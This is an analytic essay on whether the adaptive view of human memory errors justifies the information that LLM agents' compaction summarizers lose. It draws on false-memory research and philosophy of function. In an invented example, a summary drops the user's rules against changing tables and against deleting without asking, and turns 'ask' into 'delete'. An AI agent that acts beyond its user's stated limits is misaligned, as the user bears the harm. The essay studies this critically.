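# Whether the adaptive argument for human memory errors applies to AI agents' summarizers

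## What do agent summarizers do, and why are they compared with human memory?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task over many steps by using tools, such as a search engine or a command line. An agent that works for hours produces more text than the model can process at once, so the software around the model periodically replaces the agent's history with a shorter text, usually a summary that a model writes, and the agent continues from that. The summary loses information, so the agent may repeat work it has finished or break a rule that the user gave it at the start. Some researchers respond that human memory also loses information and works better as a result. They draw on the adaptive argument from psychology, which holds that many memory errors arise from processes that benefit the person remembering, and so are not mere defects.

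### Why the history outgrows the model

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that most coding agents share. The program sends the model its standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model replies with text and sometimes a request to run a tool. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the history and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without a tool request. The program removes nothing from the history, so a long file that the agent opened in its second step is still part of the input at the fiftieth.

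The context window is the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at once, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). Agents' windows now hold from about 200,000 to a million tokens, and a single run on a demanding software task can fill several hundred thousand. Even before the window is full, models have a problem that Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* calls "context rot": the more text the window holds, the less accurately the model recalls any one item in it.

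Many agents have enough disk space to keep a full transcript of the session, and in principle the program could write a fresh summary from it before every call. Tirmazi and colleagues calculated that summarizing a history of 800,000 tokens in 100,000 tokens would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes each time, at the rates and speed of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Deployed agents instead summarize once and carry the summary forward.

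### One compaction, step by step

Compaction replaces an agent's accumulated history with a shorter text so that the agent can keep working. The program counts tokens and compacts the history when the count passes a threshold. Most agents set this threshold at 90 to 95% of the context window, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). Inspect, the model-testing software from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), defaults to 90%. Anthropic's developer guide, *Compaction*, gives a default of 150,000 tokens.

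The program then sends the history to a summarizer, often the same model that does the task, with an instruction to summarize it. In its default instruction, Anthropic tells the model that the summary will replace the raw history and asks for anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings". Salle and colleagues used a more specific prompt that lists what to include: what the agent did, which files it is changing, what remains to do, and "key user requests, constraints, or preferences that should persist".

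The program then builds a new context from the standing instructions and the summary. Some programs also add the last few turns word for word, an option described in Anthropic's *Compaction overview*. The coding agent Claude Code adds the five files it opened most recently. The agent then resumes work, and the context fills up again. The next time the summarizer runs, the oldest part of the history it receives is its own earlier summary.

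An invented example shows what can happen to the contents. A user asks an agent to speed up the invoice export of a small web shop. After ten entries the program triggers a compaction, and the summarizer writes three lines:

- Goal: faster invoice export. It now uses one query and takes about 10 seconds, down from 94.
- Swiss rounding fixed. One test still fails, on a credit note.
- Next: repair that test, then delete the unused folder exports_old.

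| Entry in the history | What became of it |
|---|---|
| 1. The user asks for a faster export, forbids changes to the database tables and tells the agent to ask before deleting anything. | Goal kept, both constraints dropped |
| 2. The agent finds the export code in the file export.py. | Dropped |
| 3. The code turns out to query the database 4,200 times, once per invoice. | Dropped |
| 4. A trial run takes 94 seconds. | Kept |
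| 5. The agent rewrites the code to use a single query. | Kept |
| 6. The export takes 11 seconds, but two tests fail. | Altered to "about 10 seconds"; the count of two dropped |
| 7. The user explains that Swiss invoices round to five centimes. | Rule dropped, topic kept |
| 8. The agent corrects the rounding. A test on a credit note dated 29 February still fails. | Kept without the date |
| 9. The agent comes across a folder, exports_old, that no code seems to use. | Altered: "seems" has gone |
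| 10. The agent plans to repair the test and then ask the user about the folder. | Altered: "ask" has become "delete" |

Most of this is harmless, since the agent can find the file again by searching and the date by running the test. It can't recover the two constraints this way, because they existed only in the user's message. A constraint is an instruction about what an agent must not do, or must do first, as distinct from its goal. Salle and colleagues found the same imbalance in 44 real coding sessions, where summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

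The second compaction cannot restore what the first left out, because the summarizer no longer receives the original message. In one of Salle and colleagues' benchmarks, the task included three rules against cheating. On average, about one of them was missing from the first summary and about two from the tenth. Such measurements are new. *What to Keep, What to Forget*, a survey published in July 2026, found that almost nobody had measured the losses from repeated compaction.

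Engineers call such a process lossy, meaning that nobody can recover the original from the result. *KVMem* (2026) states formally that two different histories, *H*₁ and *H*₂, can have the same summary, *C*(*H*₁) = *C*(*H*₂), where *C* is the compaction step. A model that receives only the summary cannot determine which history took place. For example, a history in which the user had told the agent to delete old folders freely could have produced the same three-line summary. The summarizer also has to select what to keep before anyone knows what later steps will require.

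Some loss is therefore unavoidable, but much of it may not be. Tirmazi and colleagues placed 15,000 items in the context of Anthropic's compaction service and stated that the result would be used only to answer whether a given item had been on the list. After compaction, the answers were close to guesswork. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for such questions, made far fewer errors in the same space. Long lists of arbitrary items are a hard test for a summarizer, but the result shows that lack of space alone cannot explain the loss.

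Most developers make a summarizer just by giving an existing model a written instruction like the ones above. Others train the model to summarize. The company Cursor, for example, has its coding model Composer summarize its own work during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

### The comparison with human memory

The most modest comparison concerns capacity. Anthropic's engineers liken the model's limited "attention budget" to human working memory, and an agent's use of files to people's use of inboxes and bookmarks. Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *REMORY* that people hold only a few chunks of information in mind at once but can still pursue projects for years because they draw on long-term memory. They take this as a reason to repair what a summary loses by giving the agent more than the summary. Their trained network adds a block of numerical "memory tokens",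 which the model reads after the text. These raised the model's score for attributing claims to the right source documents from 57 to 61, while the same amount of extra text made no difference.

The comparison also covers what kind of information is kept. *Do You Remember?* (2026), a paper on models that process images, cites the psychologist Frederic Bartlett's finding that people retain the gist of an experience and lose the specifics, and draws a direct parallel with a model that discards pixels and preserves meaning. The description also fits text summaries. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) gives the example of a summary that records that a cancer drug works against several related enzymes but omits the measurements of how well it works against each.

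Other papers start from constructive memory, the theory that people build a representation of the past from stored fragments and general knowledge instead of replaying a record. *MemHarness* (2026) calls human remembering "reconstructive rather than reproductive" and has agents critique and rework a retrieved memory before acting on it. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) models an agent's recall on the way one cue reactivates the next. Both systems reconstruct a memory when the agent needs it and knows what it is for. A summarizer works earlier, without knowing how the memory will be used, so any benefit these systems get from reconstruction is only weak evidence for compaction.

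The boldest version of the comparison treats the loss of information itself as a benefit. *Selective Forgetting* (2026) infers from research on people and on neural networks that effective memory needs to retain information selectively rather than accumulate it endlessly. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes methods that let an agent's stored entries weaken with age, as human memories do. *FadeMem* (2026) offers some of the better evidence. Its memory store, whose entries decay according to their relevance, use and age, took up 45% less space, and retrieval and reasoning across several facts improved on three benchmarks. This is a good result for a designed rule of forgetting, but it doesn't show whether a summarizer's omissions, which follow no such rule, are beneficial.

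### Two defences of forgetting

Tran, Steenhuis and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting as a Feature*, make the inference in general terms. In people, they write, forgetting helps to prioritize relevant evidence and to adapt when circumstances change. Language models also discount older evidence in their context, so this too may be a "functional adaptation mechanism". Their model of the process modifies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on new evidence:

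*p*ₜ(θ) ∝ *p*(*D*ₜ | θ) · [*p*ₜ₋₁(θ)]^γ

Here θ is the state of the world, *D*ₜ is the newest observation and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, all observations count equally. With γ = 0.9, an observation ten steps back has about a third the weight of a new one (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). They also propose probabilistic memory prompting, which keeps a random sample of the history. Entry *i* of *t* is sampled with a weight proportional to e^(−λ(*t*−*i*)), so recent entries are more likely to be kept.

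Tran and colleagues announce comparisons with human data and a test of their sampling method, but their results section covers a different technique, "Reflective Confidence", in which a model stops to correct itself when its confidence drops. The technique raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 80.4% to 84.6%, but this result has no bearing on forgetting. They report no human data and no measured value of γ.

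Discounting entries by age also has a drawback for agents. It makes sense for evidence about a changing world, where old observations mislead, but a user's constraint holds until the user lifts it. Such constraints often appear at the very start of the history, and with λ = 0.3 the first of ten entries would carry about a fifteenth of the weight of the last.

Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) go further and call forgetting "not a bug, but a feature" in both people and machines. They argue that human memory evolved forgetting mechanisms that serve efficiency, emotional regulation and learning, and that an agent short of resources needs the same. *FSFM*, their selective-forgetting framework from the telecoms company China Mobile, scores each stored record for quality, business value, recency and risk, and deletes the lowest scorers whenever the store exceeds 70% of capacity. They compared it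 with a system that deleted nothing, using about 440,000 customer-service records from one province and a similar number from all over China.

Storage fell by 30% because Gu and colleagues had set that limit. The average query took 8.56 seconds instead of 11.12, and the system removed all 1,000 dangerous records that they had planted. But the figures are odd for a demonstration of selective forgetting. In the single-province test, the system kept 70.4% of the records classed as important and 99.99% of those classed as general, a category defined as low-quality, generic or navigation-only content. Random deletion under the same limit would have kept about as many of the important records. Gu and colleagues also did not test whether the assistant served customers better afterwards. The results do show that a smaller store is faster to search and that a filter can catch harmful material, but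 neither finding depends on a likeness to human memory.

### The argument in numbered form

Written out in full, the argument that would carry the defence from people to summarizers runs as follows.

1. People and agents both have to work from a reduced version of their past, because neither can keep all of it in active use.
2. Both reduce it in a similar way, keeping the gist and losing or altering details.
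3. In people, the resulting errors come from processes that benefit the one who remembers, and so are not mere defects.
4. **(Open to doubt)** Those errors were shaped by their costs, since a way of remembering that did too much harm would not have lasted. The same is true of a summarizer's losses.
5. **(Open to doubt)** Other people and external records, such as diaries and files, keep the errors in check. They do the same for a summarizer's losses.
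6. Therefore a summarizer's losses also come from a process that is useful on the whole, and are not mere defects.

The first two premises are roughly right, and the third is a claim about psychology. The argument depends mainly on the fourth and fifth. Losing information in the same pattern as human memory is not enough to support the conclusion, since a careless clerk's notes also keep the gist and lose details.

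Nothing in the compaction cycle guarantees the fourth premise. If the agent in the example deletes the folder, the user suffers the harm, and the summarizer will keep leaving out such instructions unless a developer notices and rewrites the prompt, or the harm is reflected in a training signal. As for the fifth, the full transcript may well be on disk, but nothing in the three lines indicates that it contains a rule worth looking up. The user remembers the rule and could object, but only if she sees the plan before the agent deletes the folder.

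## In what sense are human memory errors said to be adaptive?

The third premise, that memory errors come from processes that benefit the person remembering, owes most of its current form to the Harvard psychologist Daniel Schacter. *On the evolution of a functional approach to memory* (Schacter, 2021) sorts memory failures into seven "sins". Three are kinds of forgetting: transience (information becomes harder to recall over time), absent-mindedness (a lapse involving both attention and memory) and blocking (a temporary failure to retrieve something stored). Three are distortions: misattribution (assigning a memory to the wrong source), suggestibility (forming a false memory because of someone else's suggestion) and bias (rewriting the past to suit present beliefs and feelings). The seventh is persistence, the return of unwanted memories.

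These failures can do great harm. Mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to more than 75% of the first 250 convictions that DNA evidence overturned in the United States, and every summer some parents forget an infant in the back of a hot car. Schacter nevertheless calls the sins "adaptive" because he regards them as consequences of processes that make memory useful. The word has several senses, and the argument about summarizers depends on a stronger one than Schacter usually claims.

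### Three claims under one word

Suppose someone studies a list containing "bed", "rest", "awake", "tired" and "dream" and later remembers seeing "sleep", which was not on it. Calling this error adaptive could mean any of three things.

- **The benefit claim:** the error itself helps. The person is better off for remembering "sleep" than she would be with a correct memory of the list.
- **The by-product claim:** the error comes along with a process that helps. It is useful to grasp what the words have in common, and the false memory is a cost of doing so.
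- **The selection claim:** natural selection shaped the process because of that benefit. Ancestors who were better at grasping common meanings left more descendants.

Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for another. The by-product claim can be true of an error that only does harm. A process can also be useful today without having been selected for that use. Reading, for example, is very useful, but writing is too recent for natural selection to have produced the ability to read.

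Biologists distinguish between adaptations, exaptations and by-products. Schacter defines an adaptation as a feature that arose through natural selection because it increased reproductive fitness. An exaptation is a feature that now serves a different function from the one it was first selected for. Feathers are the usual example, since they probably kept animals warm before they helped birds fly. A by-product is an effect that comes with a useful trait but did not help cause the trait to be kept.

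In 1979, the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin called evolutionary by-products "spandrels", after the tapering triangular spaces where rounded arches meet beneath a dome. In the basilica of San Marco in Venice, mosaics fill these spaces so well that a visitor might think the architect had planned the building around them. Gould and Lewontin warned biologists against the same mistake of concluding that a feature exists for a particular use because it has that use.

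Schacter counts a spandrel as a kind of exaptation, meaning a by-product that has found a use. Many memory errors have no use, such as a false memory that leads to an innocent man's imprisonment, so "by-product" is the safer term for them.

### What Schacter asserts

The by-product claim is the main thesis of *Memory distortion* (Schacter, Guerin and St Jacques, 2011). The paper describes processes that help memory to work efficiently, "but as a consequence of serving that role, also produce distortions". Schacter and colleagues distinguish the strict evolutionary sense of "adaptive" from the looser sense of "beneficial". They say that the available data are not enough to decide between the two, and that their approach does not depend on the strict sense. They leave the criteria for telling an adaptation from a by-product to future research.

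In *Adaptive constructive processes and the future of memory*, Schacter (2012) uses "adaptive" to describe a beneficial characteristic and makes "no claim about the evolutionary origins" of the processes he describes.

Schacter's wording is looser elsewhere. In *Memory*, a short review from 2013, he first presents errors as costs of beneficial features, then writes that false recognition errors "can thus be viewed as adaptive" because they reflect the retention of useful information about meaning. That reason supports the claim that the errors are by-products of a useful process, but a reader could easily think he means that the errors themselves are beneficial.

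He comes closest to the selection claim in the 2021 retrospective. There he recalls asking why evolution would produce such a flawed and dangerous system, and says his 2001 book argued that transience and persistence are adaptations and that the other five sins are exaptations or spandrels. He concedes that it is often hard to tell which account fits which sin, then sets the question aside to discuss experiments. Even his case for persistence is mixed, because he argues that an animal needs durable memories of whatever nearly killed it and that intrusive memories are a consequence. On that reasoning, the durable memory is the adaptation and the intrusions are a by-product.

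Some other authors drop these qualifications. *Defending the narrative self*, a 2026 article, credits Schacter with concluding that the seven sins "serve an adaptive purpose". Gu, Xiong and colleagues make the selection claim outright when defending forgetting in AI agents. *Epistemic innocence and the production of false memory beliefs* is more careful and attributes the benefits to the mechanisms that produce false beliefs about the past.

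### The word lists

The best-known evidence comes from a procedure that James Deese devised in 1959 and Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott revived in 1995. Participants study a list of fifteen words associated with "sweet", including "sugar", "bitter", "tooth", "honey" and "chocolate", but the list omits "sweet" itself. Later they either recall the list or mark single words as old or new.

Roediger and McDermott found that people often recalled the missing word and falsely recognized such words up to 80% of the time, about as often as people recognize words they did study. The result surprised psychologists partly because they had considered list-learning one of the more reliable uses of memory. People make the error even when the experimenter tells them to avoid it, according to *Towards a unified theory of false memory for similar episodes*, and their false memories are often vivid and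 held with confidence.

*How gist and association affect false memory* describes two rival explanations. In the first, words are linked in a network, and studying a word partly activates its neighbours. All fifteen words partly activate "sweet", so it seems familiar at the test. The person should then check whether it seems familiar because they saw it, but this check sometimes fails. The second, fuzzy-trace theory, holds that people store two records of an experience, a verbatim trace of its surface and a gist trace of its meaning. Someone who consults only the gist trace will accept "sweet" because it fits the gist.

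On both accounts, the error depends on something useful, either a network of associations or a memory for meaning. A brain-imaging study by Chadwick and colleagues (2016), on which Schacter collaborated, supports this. They compared activity in the left temporal pole, a region that represents the meanings of concepts, for each missing word and the words on its list. The more similar the activity, the more often that list had produced false memories in earlier participants (*r* = 0.40), and no other region showed this relation. This correlation accounts for about 16% of the variation between lists (0.40² = 0.16), so overlap in meaning is one cause of the error among others.

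People who seem to remember only the gist may still have the details. Guerin and colleagues tested this by showing 30 participants three pictures at a time and asking them to pick the one they had studied or reject all three. Participants often picked a picture that merely resembled a studied one when it appeared beside two unrelated pictures. When it appeared beside the original, they overwhelmingly chose the original. They had evidently kept the distinguishing details but could not reach them without the right cue. An agent whose history has been compacted is worse off, because the details are no longer in its context for a cue to retrieve.

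These findings support the by-product claim. Schacter and colleagues cite a separate experiment in support of the benefit claim. Children and adults studied word lists and then solved puzzles that involved finding a word that goes with three others, such as "walk", "beauty" and "over". The answer, "sleep", was the missing word from a list they had studied. Studying the lists improved performance only when the person had falsely recalled the missing word.

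This is a real advantage, but it may not come from the error. A person who falsely recalls "sleep" has the word strongly activated, and that alone would help with the puzzle. She would presumably do just as well if she had the word in mind but knew it was not on the list. The experimenters also made the missing word the answer to the puzzle, which seldom happens outside an experiment.

This evidence shows that memory for meaning is useful now and that some errors come with it. None of it, including the word-list results, shows how the ability arose.

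### Amnesia

Patients with amnesia from damage to the medial temporal lobes, which include the hippocampus, are less likely than healthy people to falsely recognize words or pictures that only resemble what they studied. Schacter and colleagues infer that these errors normally reflect a healthy memory.

The finding rules out the view that false recognition is merely a product of weak memory, because the patients would then make more such errors, and they make fewer. But a patient who has kept neither the words nor their common theme has nothing to be misled by, so the comparison shows only that a person must retain the gist to make a gist-based error. It does not show that a healthy memory has to make the error as often as it does. Nor is it evidence of natural selection, since patients with brain damage are not an ancestral variant that lost out to people with intact memories.

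### Remembering and imagining

The third body of evidence concerns episodic memory, the memory of particular events in one's own past. In their constructive episodic simulation hypothesis, Schacter and Donna Rose Addis proposed in 2007 that people imagine future events by recombining elements of stored episodes. The future seldom repeats the past exactly, so a memory made of reusable elements is more helpful for planning than a fixed recording. But it also means that people sometimes combine the elements wrongly when they are trying to remember.

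Schwartz, in *Simulationism and the Function(s) of Episodic Memory*, lists four kinds of evidence that link the two abilities:

- Brain imaging finds a common core network at work when people remember past events and when they imagine future ones, although imagining also engages further frontal areas.
- Some patients lose both abilities together. One of them, K.C., reported "the same kind of blankness" when he tried to do either.
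- Children acquire both at about the same age, between three and four.
- Imagined and remembered events both become less vivid the further they lie from the present.

The overlap between remembering and imagining helps explain why people confuse what they imagined with what happened, but it does not mean that remembering is just a form of imagining. Andonovski et al. (2024), in *Eliminating episodic memory*, point to evidence of mechanisms and representations specific to memory.

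The adaptive argument also requires that imagining the future be useful, which the overlap alone does not show. In some settings it is useful. People usually value a reward less the longer they must wait for it, but they choose more patiently after imagining the occasion when they would enjoy the delayed reward. Researchers have found this effect in people with alcohol dependence and in people with obesity, among others. Schacter acknowledges, however, that imagined futures are unreliable. People underestimate how long their tax returns will take and misjudge how happy events will make them. In one study, participants who imagined Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 presidential election became more likely to predict that he would.

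The most convincing experiments show the useful process and the error occurring together. Carpenter and Schacter (2017) showed participants pairs of scenes that shared an object. For example, in one scene a man held a toy in a room with a white couch, and in the other a boy held the same toy in a room with a brown couch. The next day, participants had to say whether the man and the boy were connected. The experimenters also tested participants' memory of the rooms, half the scenes before this question and half after it.

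Participants who had correctly connected the man with the boy were more likely to misremember the man as being in the room with the brown couch than those who had missed the connection. The difference appeared only when the memory test came after the inference, and it held in four experiments. Poor memory in general can't explain this, because the people who made the error more often were the ones who had just got the inference right. Evidence from human participants could hardly support the by-product claim more directly.

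Lau and colleagues (2020) trained mice to fear a tone by pairing it with a shock, then played them a different, harmless tone three hours later. The mice came to fear the harmless tone too, but not when the gap was 24 hours. Neurons that store a memory stay excitable for about six hours, so a second event within that time tends to recruit some of the same cells. Silencing those cells at three hours reduced the false fear, and activating them at 24 hours increased it. The experiment shows how linking two memories can produce an error. The study assumed that this linking helps mice, but did not test it.

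Schacter (2021), in *The seven sins of memory*, admits that there was little experimental evidence for the adaptive view when he first proposed it two decades earlier, and describes the evidence since as increasingly impressive. That description is fair for the by-product claim. But the evidence concerns creativity, inference and planning in living people, and none of the experiments measured anything that bears on ancestral survival.

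### People who make more errors

Schacter and colleagues list findings from several studies that link various memory distortions with low intelligence, frontal lobe damage, temporal lobe disease, symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder and dissociative experiences, in which a person feels detached from herself or her surroundings. Yet if memory errors are signs of a memory working well, people with better cognition might be expected to make more of them.

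Schacter answers by separating the errors of healthy people from confabulation, the often elaborate false memories that can follow brain damage. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* makes the same distinction: confabulation indicates a malfunction, whereas people who falsely recognize the missing word on a list usually also recognize many words they did study. Schacter also claims only that some distortions reflect adaptive processes, and he bases that claim on the evidence already described.

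The first part addresses the patients but not low intelligence or trauma. But proneness to false memories does not seem to be a single trait, and this helps with the link to low intelligence. *False Memory ≠ False Memory* reports an experiment in which the same participants studied word lists and also received misleading information about an event they had witnessed. Both procedures produced strong effects, yet people who were prone to one kind of error were no more prone to the other. The study that found the link with low intelligence used misleading information, so it may have little bearing on the word lists. The study of post-traumatic stress did use word lists, however, so this reply does not apply to it.

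The two steps that the activation account distinguishes may better explain both sets of findings. A person first grasps what the words have in common, then checks where the sense of familiarity comes from. Amnesic patients do badly at the first step and so make few gist-based errors, while someone with good memory for meaning but weak checking will make many. If so, the errors can be defended as adaptive only in part, because the benefits of gist come from the first step. To the extent that an error results from poor checking, a person could have avoided it without losing those benefits.

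### Is misremembering a malfunction?

In 2014 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard argued that many ordinary cases of misremembering are not malfunctions. He reasoned that if the function of memory were to reproduce the past, we would have to say that it constantly fails, because false memories are so frequent. Its errors are also systematic, which one would not expect if it were simply breaking down. He concluded that remembering is one operation of a larger system for thinking about what might have happened. His dissertation, *Reconstructing Memory*, describes that system as producing thoughts of what was likely to have happened, as a guide to what may happen in the future.

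Someone may remember a colleague being at a meeting that the colleague missed. If the colleague attended most such meetings, the memory is false but a reasonable estimate, and it may predict attendance at the next meeting better than an exact record of one unusual day. De Brigard (2025) looks back on this argument in *A trip down philosophy of memory lane* and calls memory errors the "natural byproduct" of reconstructive processes that help people cope with an uncertain future.

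Schwartz reconstructs the case against the traditional view of memory in three steps and finds fault with each. The first is that false-memory research shows episodic memory is often inaccurate. The second is that if its function were to remember the past accurately, it would therefore malfunction pervasively. The third is that such pervasive malfunction is implausible, so accurate remembering is not its function.

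He disputes the first, arguing that experiments designed to induce errors do not show how common errors are in daily life. *Why might animals remember?* similarly argues that memories can be reconstructions and still be reliable.

He objects to the second step because remembering tolerates a good deal of inaccuracy. Suppose Jones wants to know whether he locked his front door this morning. He recalls turning the deadbolt, though he actually locked the door-knob, and he has forgotten that it was raining. His memory is good enough for his purpose, because he did lock the door. If he needed to know which lock he had used, the same memory would be a failure. Whether an inaccuracy counts as misremembering depends on what the person needs the memory for, and laboratory error rates don't take that into account.

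As for the third step, biological traits often do their jobs poorly. The panda's "thumb," for example, is an enlarged wrist bone that strips bamboo clumsily but well enough. A trait can also last because something else makes up for its failures, as writing does for memory. Schwartz adds that "function" has several meanings in biology and philosophy, and that memory could well have more than one function, so evidence that it serves imagination is not evidence against its also serving remembering.

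Schwartz undermines an inference from memory errors to their purpose. People also have spines that distribute their weight unevenly, he notes, and nobody supposes that this must have a hidden advantage. He does not show that De Brigard is wrong about what memory does, and he says he does not mean to settle the question.

### Were the errors tuned by their costs?

The argument about summarizers needs a stronger claim than any of the three above, because its fourth premise is that the harm done by human memory errors shaped the errors. Natural selection could have favoured memory for gist without adjusting how often it misleads people. This would happen if the errors rarely led to deaths or fewer children, or if no heritable variation reduced the errors while keeping the benefit of remembering gist.

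One way biologists look for selection on memory is to check whether differences in what animals need to remember go with differences in their brains. Schacter's example of an adaptation comes from work by David Sherry and colleagues on brown-headed cowbirds. Females, unlike males, must find and remember the nests of other birds, where they lay their eggs, and they have a relatively larger hippocampus. Schacter offers no comparable evidence about false memories, such as a population in which errors were more dangerous and people made fewer of them.

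Memory errors have fared poorly when researchers have applied strict criteria for adaptation. In 2009, Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett examined a range of mistaken beliefs and asked which were adaptations in their own right. Schacter and colleagues report that only positive illusions, people's over-optimistic views of themselves, passed the test. Self-flattering memories might also qualify, but the false recognition of a word or a couch would not.

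The adaptive argument is strongest for ordinary forgetting. Schacter drew on work by John Anderson and Lael Schooler, who argued in 1991 that memories fade at roughly the rate at which people stop needing them. Tuning would produce this kind of fit between memory and environment. But the fit concerns how likely information is to be needed, not how much harm follows when it is missing. A constraint that is vital once a year would fade like any other seldom-used fact.

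Some of the worst harms are too recent to have influenced how memory evolved. Deaths of infants in hot cars increased after safety experts advised parents to move child seats to the back, away from the airbags and out of the driver's sight. Criminal trials that depend on a witness's memory of a stranger's face are also recent in evolutionary terms. Engineers have responded to the car deaths with alarms that remind the driver, and New Jersey courts have responded to mistaken identifications with better jury instructions. In both cases people added a safeguard, and memory itself did not change.

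It is reasonable to believe that natural selection shaped human memory as a whole, since a person who could remember nothing would not have survived for long without help. If so, there was a loose limit on how harmful memory errors could have been in the conditions in which people evolved. The evidence does not support the more specific idea that selection adjusted the kinds and rates of error people make today based on their harm to survival. The fourth premise is therefore doubtful for people too. A defender of summarizers who appeals to human memory can use the by-product claim from psychology, but psychology has not established that selection tuned human memory errors.

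## What makes an effect a function and not a side effect?

With every beat, a heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but pumping is its function and the sound is only a side effect. Someone who calls a summarizer's losses functional has to show that they resemble the pumping and not the sound. It isn't enough to show that the losses are regular, or that a summarizer could hardly work without losing something, because the heart's sound is also regular and hard to avoid.

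Philosophers have tried to distinguish functions from side effects by a thing's history, its role in a larger system, and the intentions of the people who make or use it. These approaches mostly agree on what hearts are for, but they disagree about things that are new, that do not work or that nobody planned. A summarizer's omissions often fit one of these descriptions.

### Functions from history

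Naming a thing's function often seems to explain why the thing exists. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright built a definition on this observation. *Functional explanation* sets it out in two parts, which amount to this:

*F is a function of X if and only if X is there because it does F, and F results from X's being there.*

By this definition, an effect is a thing's function if the thing is there because it has that effect. Hearts are there because they pump blood, not because they make a sound, so pumping is their function and the sound is a side effect. But the definition also counts some effects that aren't functions. Suppose a pebble props up a boulder in a stream, and the boulder's weight stops the current from carrying the pebble away. The pebble is there because it props up the boulder, but we wouldn't call that its function.

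The word "because" is also puzzling. A heart cannot pump until it exists, so its pumping cannot have brought it into existence. Cummins (1975) concluded in *Functional Analysis* that a function can explain a thing's presence only if the thing is an artifact or part of one. A sundial has an upright piece because someone put it there, believing that its shadow would show the time, but nobody put hearts into animals.

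Defenders of the selected-effects account reply that earlier hearts explain later ones. An animal's ancestors had hearts that pumped blood, this helped them to survive and reproduce, and so the animal has a heart too. In general:

*F is a function of X if and only if earlier things of X's kind did F, and selection kept that kind in preference to alternatives because they did F.*

Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, defends this account for biology, where the process is natural selection. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives a wider version that includes other kinds of copying, so customs, words and tools can also have functions. She adds that things can acquire what she calls a derived function. If a device has the function F and normally performs it by producing things of a certain sort, those products have the function F too. For example, the brain's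 ability to form new connections helps animals adapt to their surroundings. A new connection may have no precedent in any ancestor, but it derives a function from the ability that produced it.

The heart's sound has no function on this account. Ancestral hearts made sounds as regularly as they pumped blood, but the sounds did not help anyone survive.

The best-known objection to Millikan's definition involves an exact copy of a living person, formed by chance from scattered molecules. The copy's heart would keep it alive, but by her definition the heart would have no function, because the copy would have no ancestors. Many people find this absurd. Millikan accepts the result and compares the copy's heart to fool's gold, which can deceive people who know what "gold" means. Her definition is meant to identify what real functions have in common, not to describe how people use the word "function".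 Chemists similarly identify gold as the element with atomic number 79.

This is a good reply for bodies, since nothing that complex has ever formed by accident. It is less helpful for software, where a developer can write an instruction and have a working summarizer within hours. Such a summarizer is not an accident, but any function it has on its first run must come from the developer's purposes, because its own omissions have no history of success.

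### Selection for and selection of

The selected-effects account depends on knowing which effect selection favoured, and a successful thing usually has many effects. In *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, Sober (2008) distinguishes selection *for* a trait, where having the trait causes organisms to survive and reproduce better, from selection *of* a trait, where organisms that have it do better on average, whatever the cause.

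Sober first illustrated the difference in 1984 with his young son's toy. It is a closed cylinder containing balls of different sizes and a stack of discs with holes that get smaller from the top disc to the bottom one. When a child shakes the toy, each ball falls until it reaches a disc whose holes are too small for it, so the smallest balls end up at the bottom.

Now suppose that all the smallest balls are green. The toy still sorts by size, so a large green ball would stay near the top and a small red one would fall to the bottom. Someone who saw only the result, though, might think that the toy sorts by colour. There is selection of green balls only because there is selection for smallness.

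In nature, it is seldom this easy to see which trait is being selected for. *From Toys to Games* points out that some linked traits evolve together, although only one of them helps the organism. The philosopher Jerry Fodor went further and argued that, without a mind to choose or a law about which traits are fitter, there is no fact about which trait is selected for. Sober replies that the question is about causes. Fodor himself admits that, because of how it works, a sorting toy with round holes selects marbles for their shape and not their colour. There are mechanisms in nature too, and biologists have good evidence, for instance, of selection for resistance to the pesticide DDT.

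In these terms, there was selection for the heart's pumping but only selection of its thumping. Evolutionary by-products, such as the false memory of "sleep" after a list of related words, are like the thumping, and a summarizer's omissions could be too. If developers keep a summarizer because it is fast and cheap, they also keep everything else it does, including any tendency to drop the user's instructions. There would then be selection of that tendency, as there was of the balls' green color, but not selection for it.

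### Functions that arise within a lifetime

Natural selection works over generations, but people and animals also acquire useful traits as they live. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, argues that these can have functions in the same sense, even when nothing makes copies of itself. It is enough that one thing lasts longer than its rivals because of something it does:

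*F is a function of X if and only if doing F helped X, or earlier things of its kind, to last or multiply better than the alternatives in the same population.*

His main example is the connections between neurons. In the 1960s, experimenters covered one eye of newborn kittens. Over the next few months, most neurons in the kittens' visual cortex stopped responding to the covered eye, and they did not recover when the cover came off. Lack of use alone cannot explain this, because kittens with both eyes covered kept neurons that responded to both. Evidently, the connections from the open eye had displaced those from the covered eye because they carried visual information. Carrying that information is therefore their function.

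Learning by trial and error fits the same pattern. If an infant finds that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a soft one, it will come to prefer the piercing cry. Bringing the father is then the function of that cry.

Garson's definition keeps every function the older account recognizes, so the heart's function is still to pump. Suppose a baby finds its mother's heartbeat soothing and learns to lay its head on her chest. The habit now has the function of soothing the baby, because that is why it lasted, but the mother's heart does not gain a new function, because it would have kept thumping anyway.

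Not all learning confers functions in this way. Under Hebb's rule, the link between two neurons tends to grow stronger when one frequently activates the other. Garson says that this strengthening creates no new function by itself, because no alternative loses out. So it matters whether a summarizer's training makes different ways of summarizing compete or only strengthens whatever the model already does.

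Critics object that Garson's account gives functions to rocks. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones because they are hard, but resisting the waves is not the function of their hardness, and a rock that crumbles has not malfunctioned. Garson first replied that selection takes place in a population, whose members affect one another's chances of lasting, while rocks on a beach wear away independently. The critics then described rocks that smash into one another as they roll down a mountain, and so do affect one another's chances.

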